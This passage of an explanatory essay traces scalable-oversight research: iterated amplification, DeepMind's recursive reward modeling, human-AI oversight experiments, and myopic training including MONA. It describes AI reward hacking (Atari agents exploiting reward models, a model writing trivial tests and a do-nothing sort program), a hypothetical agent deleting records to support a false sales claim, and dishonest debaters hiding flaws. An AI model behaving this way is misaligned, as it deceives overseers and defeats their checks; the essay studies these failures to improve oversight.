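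Yudkowsky put this worry more sharply in 2018. He imagined workers who live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, which requires understanding calculus. He argued that if they did it by following rules none of them understood, no worker would know what the whole system was doing, and their good intentions would have no influence on it. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts do not guarantee a well-meaning whole. He thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be divided up, and he hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

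Christiano and colleagues argued that it is modest to assume copies of X can do better together than one copy alone. The collaboration does not have to be efficient. If ten copies do 10 percent better than one, their answers can still improve X. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They also have no careers or rivalries, because each has been trained only to solve the problem it receives. Human organizations have all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals by a wide margin.

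The comparison with organizations is reasonable for transit planning, which cities already divide among many specialists. It answers Yudkowsky's example less well, because people in organizations have years to learn what their colleagues know. The 10 percent argument also omits the ability lost in each round of training, which has to be made up for by working together, as in ALBA.

A related difficulty is that errors can accumulate. In the permutation example, H's answer about eight applications is right only if X gets both questions about four applications right. If X is right 95 percent of the time on each, and its mistakes are independent, H will be right about 90 percent of the time. X then learns from H's answers, including the wrong ones, and H uses X for questions about sixteen applications. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this, with the amplified overseer slightly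 less accurate at each level of difficulty than X had been one level below.

In 2016 Christiano suggested handling errors by having three copies each propose an action and then vote. If each copy goes wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, two go wrong together only about 3 times in 10,000. But the vote helps only if the two copies that have not gone wrong can recognize a good proposal, and he was unsure how often they could. The 2018 experiment did not include a vote.

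A further problem arises when an AI system splits the questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains it for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard claims, one of which is false. The opponent may know that there is a flaw but be unable to find it. The researchers consider this problem a weakness of many methods that split questions repeatedly, and they designed a form of debate that reduces it. In amplification, H chooses the subquestions, which should give some protection, but Christiano and his co-authors expected that a very sophisticated X might eventually choose them instead.

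### Tests of decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose training AI systems this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a scheme in which people check the easier parts of a task and their judgments carry over to the whole. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of the training method in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They had models answer the parts of a problem, combined the answers by a fixed rule, trained the models on the results, and then repeated this with harder problems. For comparison, they trained other models on those models' own direct answers to the full problems.

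The combined answers were usually much better to learn from. Small models that started with addition of up to 7 digits progressed to 23 digits, and models that could find a route through one room progressed to grids of up to 13 rooms. Models trained on their own direct answers made little or no progress on either task. Shin and colleagues also derived a simple condition for when splitting helps. Let ε be the chance that at least one part is answered wrongly, ξ the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even when all the parts are right, and ρ the model's error rate when it answers the whole problem directly. The combined answers are more accurate whenever

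ε + ξ < ρ.

They need not be perfect, therefore, only better than the model's own attempt at the whole problem.

Progress broke down in three ways. The first was compounding error. A model that solved 99.4 percent of single rooms averaged 80.9 percent on the larger grids, while one that solved 79.9 percent of single rooms reached only 19.4 percent. The second was a faulty rule for combining answers. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule added 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then joined the results into 33105 instead of 3405. Discarding problems where a digit carries from one part to the other restored progress. Filtering could not fix the third failure, which arose in a task to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule split the string in two, found the longest run in each half, and took the longer one, so it never produced a correct example of a run that crosses the join. The models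 failed on nearly all runs that extended three symbols beyond the longest run in either half.

The method also worked on more natural tasks, including questions that require several facts in sequence. On these questions, the first round of combined answers was right only 45 percent of the time for the smallest model and 65 percent for the largest, but all the models improved. The researchers or the dataset supplied the way to split each problem, as in 2018, and the models supervised themselves. The results support the claim that a model can progress from easy problems to hard ones when somebody knows how to divide them, but they don't show whether a less capable person can do the dividing.

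*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that involved people. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. Members of the public then answered the parts on which the model was least confident, and the model combined the answers into a final one. On 191 questions about which the model was especially uncertain, accuracy rose by 10 points for questions that required searching for facts, 25 points for long texts, and 18 points for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over the full benchmark, the best combination of people and model with split questions beat the model alone by only 0.3 points. Combining the model's answers with those of unaided people gained 0.4 points, and the study was too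 small to distinguish even that from chance.

Most of the largest gain, which was on the long texts, probably came from the splitting itself, because the model passed only 0.5 percent of the parts to people. Splitting made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception, which is the result most relevant to safety. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subquestions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively. In amplification, the goal exists only in how H splits and combines questions, and here a bad split lost it. A person who knew what the questions were for might have split them better, but Xu and colleagues did not test that. They also measured only how well people and models judge, without training a model on the judgments.

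Neither study had a weaker supervisor split up tasks in order to train a stronger model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the evidence on AI-assisted oversight as mixed and treats which tasks can usefully be split as an open question. For tasks that are hard to divide, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes keeping the task whole and having experts contribute only what their own specialty lets them judge. The experiments in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) support the idea that a weak supervisor can help train a stronger model by criticizing its work, without having to solve or judge the whole task. Christiano had given the operator's assistants a similar job in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, where they looked for faults in a proposal.

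## DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda

In November 2018, a month after the paper on iterated amplification, researchers at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It describes a problem, a method they hoped would solve it, and the ways the method could fail, but reports no new experiment. Three of the six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, had been DeepMind's half of the team behind the 2017 preference-learning experiment, so the paper is a good record of what they wanted to do with reward learning once it worked.

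### What to do and how to do it

Leike and his co-authors began with two examples of machines surprising people. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that no person would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favor. OpenAI's boat-racing agent surprised its designers by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. AlphaGo's move delighted people and the boat's behavior did not, only because of what people had wanted from each system. An agent therefore needs to be guided by its user's intentions if it is to find brilliant solutions and avoid degenerate ones. The researchers called the task of creating such agents the agent alignment problem.

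"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" restricted the problem to one agent and one user. It left aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine the preferences of many people, and when an agent should disobey.

Their proposed solution was the 2017 method in a more general form. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, while reinforcement learning teaches the policy how to achieve it. The feedback can be comparisons, demonstrations or examples of a finished task. Leike and colleagues gave several reasons for keeping the two kinds of learning apart:

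- The user has to judge only some of the agent's behavior.
- Developers can test the reward model separately, which tells them whether a failure comes from a wrong goal or from a lack of skill.
- They can switch to a better learning algorithm without teaching the goal again.
- The user can judge a result without knowing which of the agent's many actions produced it.

Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, was less sure that this separation was desirable. He noted that learned rewards often fail in new situations and that people find reward functions unintuitive. He suspected that if agents could work with ordinary language, he would not want anyone to translate that language into a reward for them to maximize.

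The researchers hoped that a good enough reward model would deal with a class of safety problems at once, including agents that resist being switched off, cause needless damage or cheat when nobody is watching. They argued that a suitable reward function must exist, because a function could give a reward only when the agent's history of actions and observations is one in which it behaves well. If good behavior is possible, the best policy for this reward will behave well. But this does not show that anyone can learn such a reward from a realistic amount of feedback, and the researchers spent much of the paper on why that might be hard.

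### Two assumptions and three requirements

The approach depends on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues pointed out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning had done well with other concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what a cat looks like. Yudkowsky had doubted much the same assumption about approval-directed agents, because a model that predicts people's wishes well in familiar cases may fail in unfamiliar ones.

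The second assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, people who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, but the researchers thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation. This helps only if people can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one, and Christiano had already warned that training an agent to win good ratings can work against honest explanations.

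Leike and colleagues also set three requirements for a solution. It should be scalable, so that it keeps working for agents with superhuman performance in a wide variety of areas. A method that does not scale with the agents, they wrote, "can only serve as a stopgap". It should be economical, so that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than others. And it should be pragmatic, working in practice even if it leaves some safety problems unsolved, much as physicists flew people to the moon without a complete theory of the fundamental forces.

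"Scalable" in the title of their paper thus refers to systems that outperform people. But they described the 2016 problem of scalable oversight as training an agent with sparse human feedback, and called it a narrower version of their own problem. So in late 2018, three of the people behind the 2017 experiment were still using "scalable oversight" in its original sense, even though they were working on the problem the term later came to mean.

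### Training agents to help with judging

Some tasks are too technical, too complex or too slow in their effects for a person to judge. The researchers' examples include machine code, a company's computer network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. They wrote that unaided people cannot use reward modeling for such tasks. By their own standard, the 2017 method would be a stopgap unless someone extended it.

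Their extension, recursive reward modeling, works as follows:

1. The user trains a first agent by ordinary reward modeling, on a task she can judge alone.
2. This agent helps her to judge the work of a second agent. It might summarize a large amount of material, look up information or solve a part of the problem that she has split off.
3. A reward model learns from her assisted judgments, and the second agent trains on its predictions.
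4. The second agent helps her to judge a third, and the process continues.

In practice, the researchers expected to train all the agents together, perhaps as copies of a single model.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" illustrates recursive reward modeling with an agent that writes fantasy novels, whose work the user would have to read in full to rate. In the 2017 experiment, people made 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. Comparing that many pairs of novels, at ten hours per novel, would take 110,000 hours of reading. Helper agents could instead summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. These tasks are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people can judge whether they have been done well. The user can therefore train the helpers by reward modeling too, then use their reports to rate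 each novel.

A patient reader can judge a novel without help, so in this example the help mostly saves time. The researchers' other example, an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, comes closer to work the user cannot judge. In the conference slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) broke this evaluation into a checklist: whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, and whether the experiments and proofs are correct. Helpers fill in the answers, and the user gives the paper an overall rating.

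Dividing an evaluation among helpers can leave something out. For example, if no helper checks whether a novel copies an existing one, the writing agent can copy without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues recognized this danger and suggested having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects it missed.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah raised two further difficulties. He found the scheme less recursive than iterated amplification, in which a model answers smaller questions of the same general kind as the original. Summarizing a plot is a different kind of task from writing a novel, so it is less clear that the same step can be repeated. He also noted that some outcomes take a long time to appear. An agent that teaches children mathematics may need months to produce a result anyone can evaluate, and no helper can make the children learn faster.

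### A plan and its worst flaw

Vika (2018) announced the paper in *New safety research agenda*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Leike explained the method there with a simple game. One agent proposes a plan, and another names the plan's largest weakness. The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly.

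Suppose the plan is to move a company's files to a new server over a weekend, and the critic points out that there is no backup if the transfer fails. The user might never have thought of this, but she can check it once the critic mentions it. Her verdict on the objection trains the critic, and her verdict on the plan trains the planner. The planner learns to make plans that withstand criticism, which makes it harder for the critic to find good objections.

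The game resembles Christiano's earlier scheme with a proposer and a challenger, but here the critic has to say what is wrong. In the earlier scheme, the challenger mainly decided which proposals the operator should look at, while other assistants looked for faults.

Leike and colleagues described what the game adds using the logical symbols ∃, "there exists", and ∀, "for all". In ordinary reward modeling, the agent searches for some behavior x that the user will accept. If φ(x) means that she accepts it, the agent is trying to show that

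∃x. φ(x).

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once can take an enormous amount of computing, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. DeepMind's researchers took this as support for their assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it.

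In Leike's game, let φ(x, y) mean that the user still accepts plan x after considering objection y. The planner now needs a plan that survives every possible objection:

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y).

The user considers only one objection, but if the critic has found the worst one, a plan that survives it will survive the others too. A further agent could search for the best reply to the objection, which would add another "there exists", and so on. Mathematicians can write almost every statement they care about with a finite number of these alternations. The researchers therefore thought that recursive reward modeling might cover a very wide range of tasks. They took the analogy from a 2018 paper on debate by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

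In the discussion under Vika's post, Christiano called the analogy loose, because training does not find the best possible action at each step. This matters most for the words "for all". A trained critic finds only the flaws it has learned to find, so a plan that wins the game may still have a worse flaw. The logical version also assumes that the user's verdict is correct. Checking φ is mechanical, but a person can dismiss a serious objection or accept a false one. The analogy shows which problems the method could solve if the agents were perfect and the judge were reliable, conditions that real training does not meet.

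### Ten levels with a 5 percent chance of failure

A mistake by one agent can affect the next, since the user relies on the first when judging the second. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether such errors accumulate.

Suppose that each level of training has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that ten levels in a row all succeed is

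0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or about 60 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of ten successes, each level could fail only about 0.5 percent of the time.

Real failures would probably not be independent. Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so the critic may overlook exactly what the planner overlooked. But a later agent might also notice and correct an earlier mistake. The researchers suggested encouraging this by using groups of agents, or by training agents to search for errors. They thought that if errors stayed within limits, one could argue for the safety of the whole chain by mathematical induction, since the first agent is aligned and every aligned agent helps to produce another. The calculation shows why the second part of this argument has to be very reliable, since a step that almost always works is not enough when there are many steps.

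### Five challenges

The researchers expected difficulties even without recursion, and grouped them into five challenges:

1. **Amount of feedback.** People may be unable to afford enough judgments for the reward model to learn what they want.
2. **Feedback distribution.** A reward model is most reliable in situations like those it learned from, but a learning agent keeps reaching new ones.
3. **Reward hacking.** The agent may exploit mistakes in the reward model, or interfere with the feedback or with the computer that stores the reward.
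4. **Unacceptable outcomes.** Some actions are too harmful to try even once, so the agent has to learn to avoid them without experiencing the result.
5. **Reward-result gap.** The agent may behave badly even though its reward model is right, for example because it never explored enough to find the best behavior.

They thought the greatest weakness of their approach might be that agents could exploit the reward model's mistakes. Their main illustration came from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, published that month by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI (2018). The researchers trained agents on nine games. The agents started by imitating an expert player and then improved by learning from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons in place of a person.

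To test the reward models, the researchers took them from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behavior that the reward models overrated, so the predicted reward rose while the true score fell sharply.

In the 2017 experiment, agents also went wrong when feedback stopped early, but those reward models had been trained only on unskilled play. Here the reward models had already trained one agent successfully, and a new agent still found their weaknesses. A good result with one agent is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe for another agent to optimize. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. But in most of these experiments the rater knew the true score and could not be misled, so they tested whether new feedback corrects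 the reward model, not what happens when the rater is wrong.

In most games, feedback from human raters worked about as well as the program's, but it was clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Raters tried to encourage promising exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in certain directions, but agents sometimes got stuck repeating unproductive behavior.

Leike and colleagues proposed collecting feedback throughout training and asking users about dangerous situations before they arise. An agent that plans ahead could also check a proposed action with the reward model before taking it. Other agents could search for ways to fool the reward model so that users could correct it.

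None of this deals with a user whose own judgment has become unreliable. Wei Dai, a forum member, commented on Vika's post that a very capable agent might change its user's surroundings so much that she faces choices unlike any she has experience with. Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the paper's scope. Dai replied that without an account of how people's judgment fails, it is hard even to define what it means to align an agent with one user.

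### Does AI assistance improve people's judgment?

Recursive reward modeling needs helpers that make people better at noticing when an AI system is wrong. A helper could raise people's average accuracy without doing this, by persuading them to agree with an AI that is usually right, and recent experiments often found this pattern.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, compared the judgments of 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about unsafe or deceptive AI behavior. Groups of three were right 62.5 percent of the time without help, 61.7 percent when an AI suggested three possible answers with a short reason for each, and 64.5 percent when an AI split the task into parts. But on the questions that the AI model got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 37 to 21 percent with the suggested answers, and from about 36 to 22 percent with the split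 tasks. Their accuracy at recognizing detailed plans for unsafe actions also fell, from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with the suggested answers and 84.9 percent with the split tasks. An overseer needs assistance to improve accuracy in both cases. However, the researchers did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of assistance, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the declines.

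In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency to defer. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question a chatbot whose answers were right 75 percent of the time. After the conversation, people were right 71 percent of the time, well above their unaided score but below the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's answer. Some participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They did no better overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs confirmation.

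Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy stops helping once the AI knows everything its overseer knows, the situation recursive reward modeling is meant for.

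The kind of help matters a great deal. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual claims in text written by Google's Gemini models. A separate AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, but far less often when its confidence was low. The researchers therefore had people rate 611 claims on which it was less sure, and showed different groups different parts of its work. These are the results for the 280 claims on which it was least confident:

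| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only the search results with quoted evidence helped people when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. When the researchers used the AI's verdicts for the confident cases and the majority view of people shown this evidence for the rest, accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent with unaided people. But once the raters had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence along with everything else made them less accurate.

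Leike's game of plan and flaw is closer to an argument between two AI systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested such arguments with 507 human judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two AIs that each defended one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one statement and answered questions. This supports having a second agent look for faults, though 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Jain and his co-authors found no benefit in showing fact-checkers two opposing AI analyses.

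In recursive reward modeling, AI systems gradually take over more of the evaluation, so how well they judge matters too. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when weaker AI models judged the debates. In one test, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences, based on tests in which one model proposed an answer and another criticized it. Criticism helped a weak judge only if the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who had seen only the proposer's opening case, and if the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarize. Leike's game therefore needs both an insightful critic and a user who checks its criticism.

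Very few experiments have added further levels. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging becomes easier at each level, from an answer to a criticism of it to a criticism of that criticism. They gave 32 people exam questions that were too hard for most of them. On mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8 percent of the time. Reading a large model's answers raised this to 68.8 percent, and also reading its criticisms of those answers raised it to 70.3 percent. With one more level of criticism, it fell to 65.6 percent, slightly above the model's own 64.1 percent at the level before. The samples were small, so the fall may be due to chance, but most of the benefit came from the first level of AI help.

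None of these studies trained a chain of agents the way Leike and his co-authors proposed. The helpers were mostly general-purpose models, and nobody rewarded them for making people's judgments more accurate, so the results do not refute recursive reward modeling. They do count against the hope that a capable assistant will make a person a better overseer by default, and they support using assistants that present evidence or objections a person can check.

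### Emails, certificates and a "minimal viable product"

Leike and colleagues wanted a method that would work for superhuman agents, and they ended the agenda by describing how their program might lead to aligned agents beyond human-level performance. They also proposed safety certificates, which would give outsiders evidence that a system is trustworthy. A certificate might be a score on a secret test held by a third party, or a formal proof that a computer can check. They hoped certificates could show that a developer had acted responsibly and complied with regulations, and help to defuse competition.

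They also wanted machine learning to move beyond games and help with everyday tasks, from ordering food and answering emails to running a business. They suggested that alignment research might be the key to overcoming future bottlenecks to deploying machine learning in the real world. These remarks come closer to product tuning than anything in the 2017 paper. A reader who looked only at them could reasonably conclude that DeepMind wanted reward models to build useful assistants.

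The paper's most commercial-sounding phrase is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it seems. The researchers wrote that they were aiming for "a minimal viable product that suffices to achieve agent alignment in practice". In business, a minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The researchers meant a method that would align agents well enough without solving every safety problem, not a product for DeepMind to sell. The paper's second mention of emails is an example of danger, since there are emails that a personal assistant should never write.

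The economical requirement explains why safety researchers would care so much about usefulness. If an aligned agent costs twice as much to train as an unaligned one, or does its job noticeably worse, a developer under pressure from competitors has a reason to build the unaligned one, and a safety method can't protect anyone if developers don't use it. Leike and colleagues gave this reason, as Christiano had in his 2017 slides. When Leike presented the agenda in January 2019, the slide of requirements listed only two, "Economical" and "Scalable".

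This argument also makes the authors' motives harder to identify. If safety requires a useful method, a safety researcher and a product developer will both try to make the method cheap, capable and easy to deploy, so an interest in usefulness cannot show which of them wrote a paper. A skeptic might add that a company's researchers have a convenient conclusion if safety requires what the company would want anyway. That is a fair reason not to accept the argument as proof of good intentions, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

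Recursion is better evidence of DeepMind's motives. DeepMind did not need it for agents that played Atari games, where people could judge the results themselves, and it would make training more complicated. It is meant to extend reward modeling to work that people cannot evaluate unaided. This suggests that by November 2018 Leike and his co-authors saw reward learning as part of a larger scheme for overseeing such work. However, most of the paper is about making ordinary reward modeling reliable, and its suggestions for immediate experiments did not single out recursion.

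### A plan reached "mostly independently"

Wei Dai asked under Vika's post whether the agenda was a subset of Christiano's program, since Christiano had already described something very similar, including the recursive use of reward models. Leike answered that he was not entirely sure. While developing recursive reward modeling, he and his colleagues had thought of amplification as something quite different: training a model to imitate the steps of an expert's reasoning. They adopted a broader view after consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on breaking reasoning into smaller tasks, so the published paper presents recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification.

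Christiano agreed that the agenda fitted his framework, but his understanding was that the DeepMind researchers had arrived at it "mostly independently". His statement is more credible because he had reason to claim the idea if he thought they had taken it from him. The independence was only partial, since Leike and Christiano had worked together on the 2017 experiment, and Christiano and Amodei both gave detailed comments on the agenda before its publication.

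The exchange suggests that the six researchers who wrote the 2017 paper did not share a plan to build reward learning first and add AI assistance later. If they had, Leike probably would not have thought of Christiano's program as something quite different. The exchange also suggests that the idea of AI assistance did not depend on one person. Researchers who worry about superhuman systems and train agents on human judgments will soon ask what to do when those judgments fail. Using the trained agents to help is a natural answer, and people on both sides of the collaboration reached it.

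The agenda appeared 17 months after the 2017 paper, so it can show how Leike, Martic and Legg later viewed the experiment, but not what they had intended. They cited the experiment as one of several prototypes of learning from human feedback and did not call it the first stage of an earlier plan. They may have had assisted evaluation in mind from the beginning, or they may have turned to it after seeing what the method could do and where it failed. The second possibility is somewhat more likely for DeepMind's half of the team, because their own 2017 announcement did not mention agents that help people judge. For Christiano, the January 2017 slides are better evidence of his intentions because they predate the experiment.

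## Rating actions or rating outcomes: where the built method departs from approval-direction

Christiano's approval-directed agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly at that moment. Reinforcement learning trained the agents in the 2017 experiment to collect the largest total of predicted rewards over time, so a step that scored badly could still be worth taking if it led to high scores later. Both designs rely on a learned model of human judgment, but agents like those in the experiment can learn a plan whose purpose their overseer does not understand.

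### Two steps in numbers

Suppose an AI agent has to summarize a company's sales in two actions, and an overseer rates each action from 0 to 1. The agent can start by checking this year's figures, which seems sensible to the overseer, or by deleting last year's, which looks like pointless tidying. If it checks the figures, the best it can do next is write an accurate summary of a mediocre year. But if it deletes last year's figures, it can claim record growth, and the overseer can no longer compare the claim with them.

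| First step | Rating | Best second step | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check this year's figures | 0.5 | Accurate summary | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Delete last year's figures | 0.3 | False claim of record growth | 1.0 | 1.3 |

An agent that maximizes its total rating will delete the figures. Myopic training reinforces each action only by its immediate rating, so a myopic agent compares 0.5 with 0.3 and checks the figures. It gains nothing by preparing the deception, even if it could predict that the deception would work.

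Many agents fall between these extremes, because reinforcement learning often counts later rewards for less. It multiplies a reward one step ahead by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. Deleting the figures then pays if

0.3 + γ × 1.0 > 0.5 + γ × 0.6,

which holds whenever γ is above one half. The myopic agent has a γ of 0, while most reinforcement learning uses values close to 1.

Myopia only keeps the agent from deleting last year's figures to prepare for a false claim. If somebody else had already deleted them, the myopic agent would still claim record growth, because that would earn the highest available rating.

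Myopia also has a drawback. Suppose the odd-looking first step had been an unusual analysis that made an excellent summary possible. With the same ratings, the myopic agent would skip it. It would do the analysis only if the overseer understood its purpose and rated it above 0.5 straight away. Arthur's overseer, who considers each action at length, is supposed to judge actions this way, so that the foresight comes from him and not from the training algorithm.

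The raters in 2017 provided a little foresight of this kind when they preferred Enduro clips in which the agent was closing in on the next car. But they judged only what a clip showed, and the algorithm had to learn which earlier actions led to the good clips.

### Who works out which actions mattered

DeepMind's 2018 agenda listed myopic reinforcement learning among the alternatives to its own approach. Leike and his co-authors thought myopic agents might be safer, because many kinds of unwanted behavior bring reward only after several steps. They named two such methods, TAMER, whose agent takes the action with the highest predicted score, and COACH, which treats a person's feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behavior.

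They objected that these methods leave the person to solve the credit assignment problem, working out which of many actions produced a good or bad result. To teach a backflip, the trainer would have to recognize a good push before the robot left the ground. An algorithm that maximizes total reward can discover by trial and error which pushes lead to good landings. Leike and his co-authors therefore expected myopic agents to be less ingenious and to perform worse. The person would also have to foresee any long-term harm. They still thought myopic methods might be enough for tasks where people can easily assign credit, or might serve as building blocks in a scheme such as iterated amplification.

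Christiano had argued that actions are easier to judge than outcomes, whereas the DeepMind researchers considered it an advantage of reward modeling that a user can judge a result without knowing which actions produced it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano was thinking of whole futures, which nobody can inspect, and Leike and his co-authors were thinking of results that a person can look at, such as a completed backflip. Judging results works well when they are quick and visible and the agent cannot affect how they look. In the sales example the agent does affect how they look, so the overseer would do better to ask why it is deleting records.

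RLHF as first built therefore did not implement approval-direction. Even Christiano's later scheme with a proposer and a challenger had each learner maximize the score of one output at a time, and the 2017 system did not have that restriction. The reason was probably practical, since a simulated robot acts many times a second and nobody can rate the force at each joint. The change does not count against a safety motive, because learning a reward from people was itself meant to prevent reward hacking. But it is a reason not to call the experiment a first version of the 2014 proposal, since several of Christiano's safety arguments relied on the agent choosing each action based on that action's own rating.

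### Single replies and long tasks

RLHF came closer to approval-direction when companies applied it to chatbots. A person typically compares two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score whole replies. If the reply counts as one action, it has no later rewards to affect, so maximizing total reward is the same as maximizing the immediate rating. The rater also judges how good the reply seems without waiting to see what happens when the user follows its advice.

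Some differences from approval-direction remain. A reply may contain hundreds of words, and training reinforces all of them based on the whole reply's score, so an early sentence can prepare the reader to accept a later one. Unlike Arthur, the trained model doesn't consult predicted ratings when it produces its reply. A short horizon also doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a model can tell users what they probably want to hear within a single reply.

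On longer tasks, the method departs from approval-direction again. An AI agent that repairs software may read files, run commands and edit code for hundreds of steps before an automatic test, rather than a person, scores the result. If training reinforces every step based on that score, the agent can learn to take individual steps that nobody would have approved.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

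Researchers at Google DeepMind returned to per-action approval with these longer tasks in mind. Their paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Lindner and Shah wrote in a post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, that the approval part draws on Christiano's approval-directed agents. In the discussion, one co-author added that he had probably got the idea from Christiano or his blog. This makes MONA a more direct descendant of the 2014 proposal than RLHF is.

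Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximize its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA replaces that sum with the overseer's opinion. If rᴵ is the reward for the step itself and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, the agent takes the action with the highest

rᴵ + rᴬ.

Under MONA, the overseer can spend any amount of time on the estimate and may ask the agent to explain itself, but must not look at the action's results. Christiano had suggested a similar safeguard, in which the overseer gives the rating he would give if the action had not taken place. Christiano also suggested that the overseer might rate actions in hindsight, which would break MONA's rule.

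Farquhar and colleagues wanted the method to prevent multi-step reward hacks, even ones the overseer cannot detect. In these hacks, an agent must combine at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. The researchers used a formal model of incentives to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. Both kinds of agent have an incentive to make the present action look better than it is.

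Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. They gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards for each step as MONA, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps. The comparison was therefore a fair test of myopia, and it also showed that rating each step isn't enough by itself.

Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, but not for tests that covered the problem well. The researchers told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.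 The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

**Judging loan applications.** The model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is

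0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

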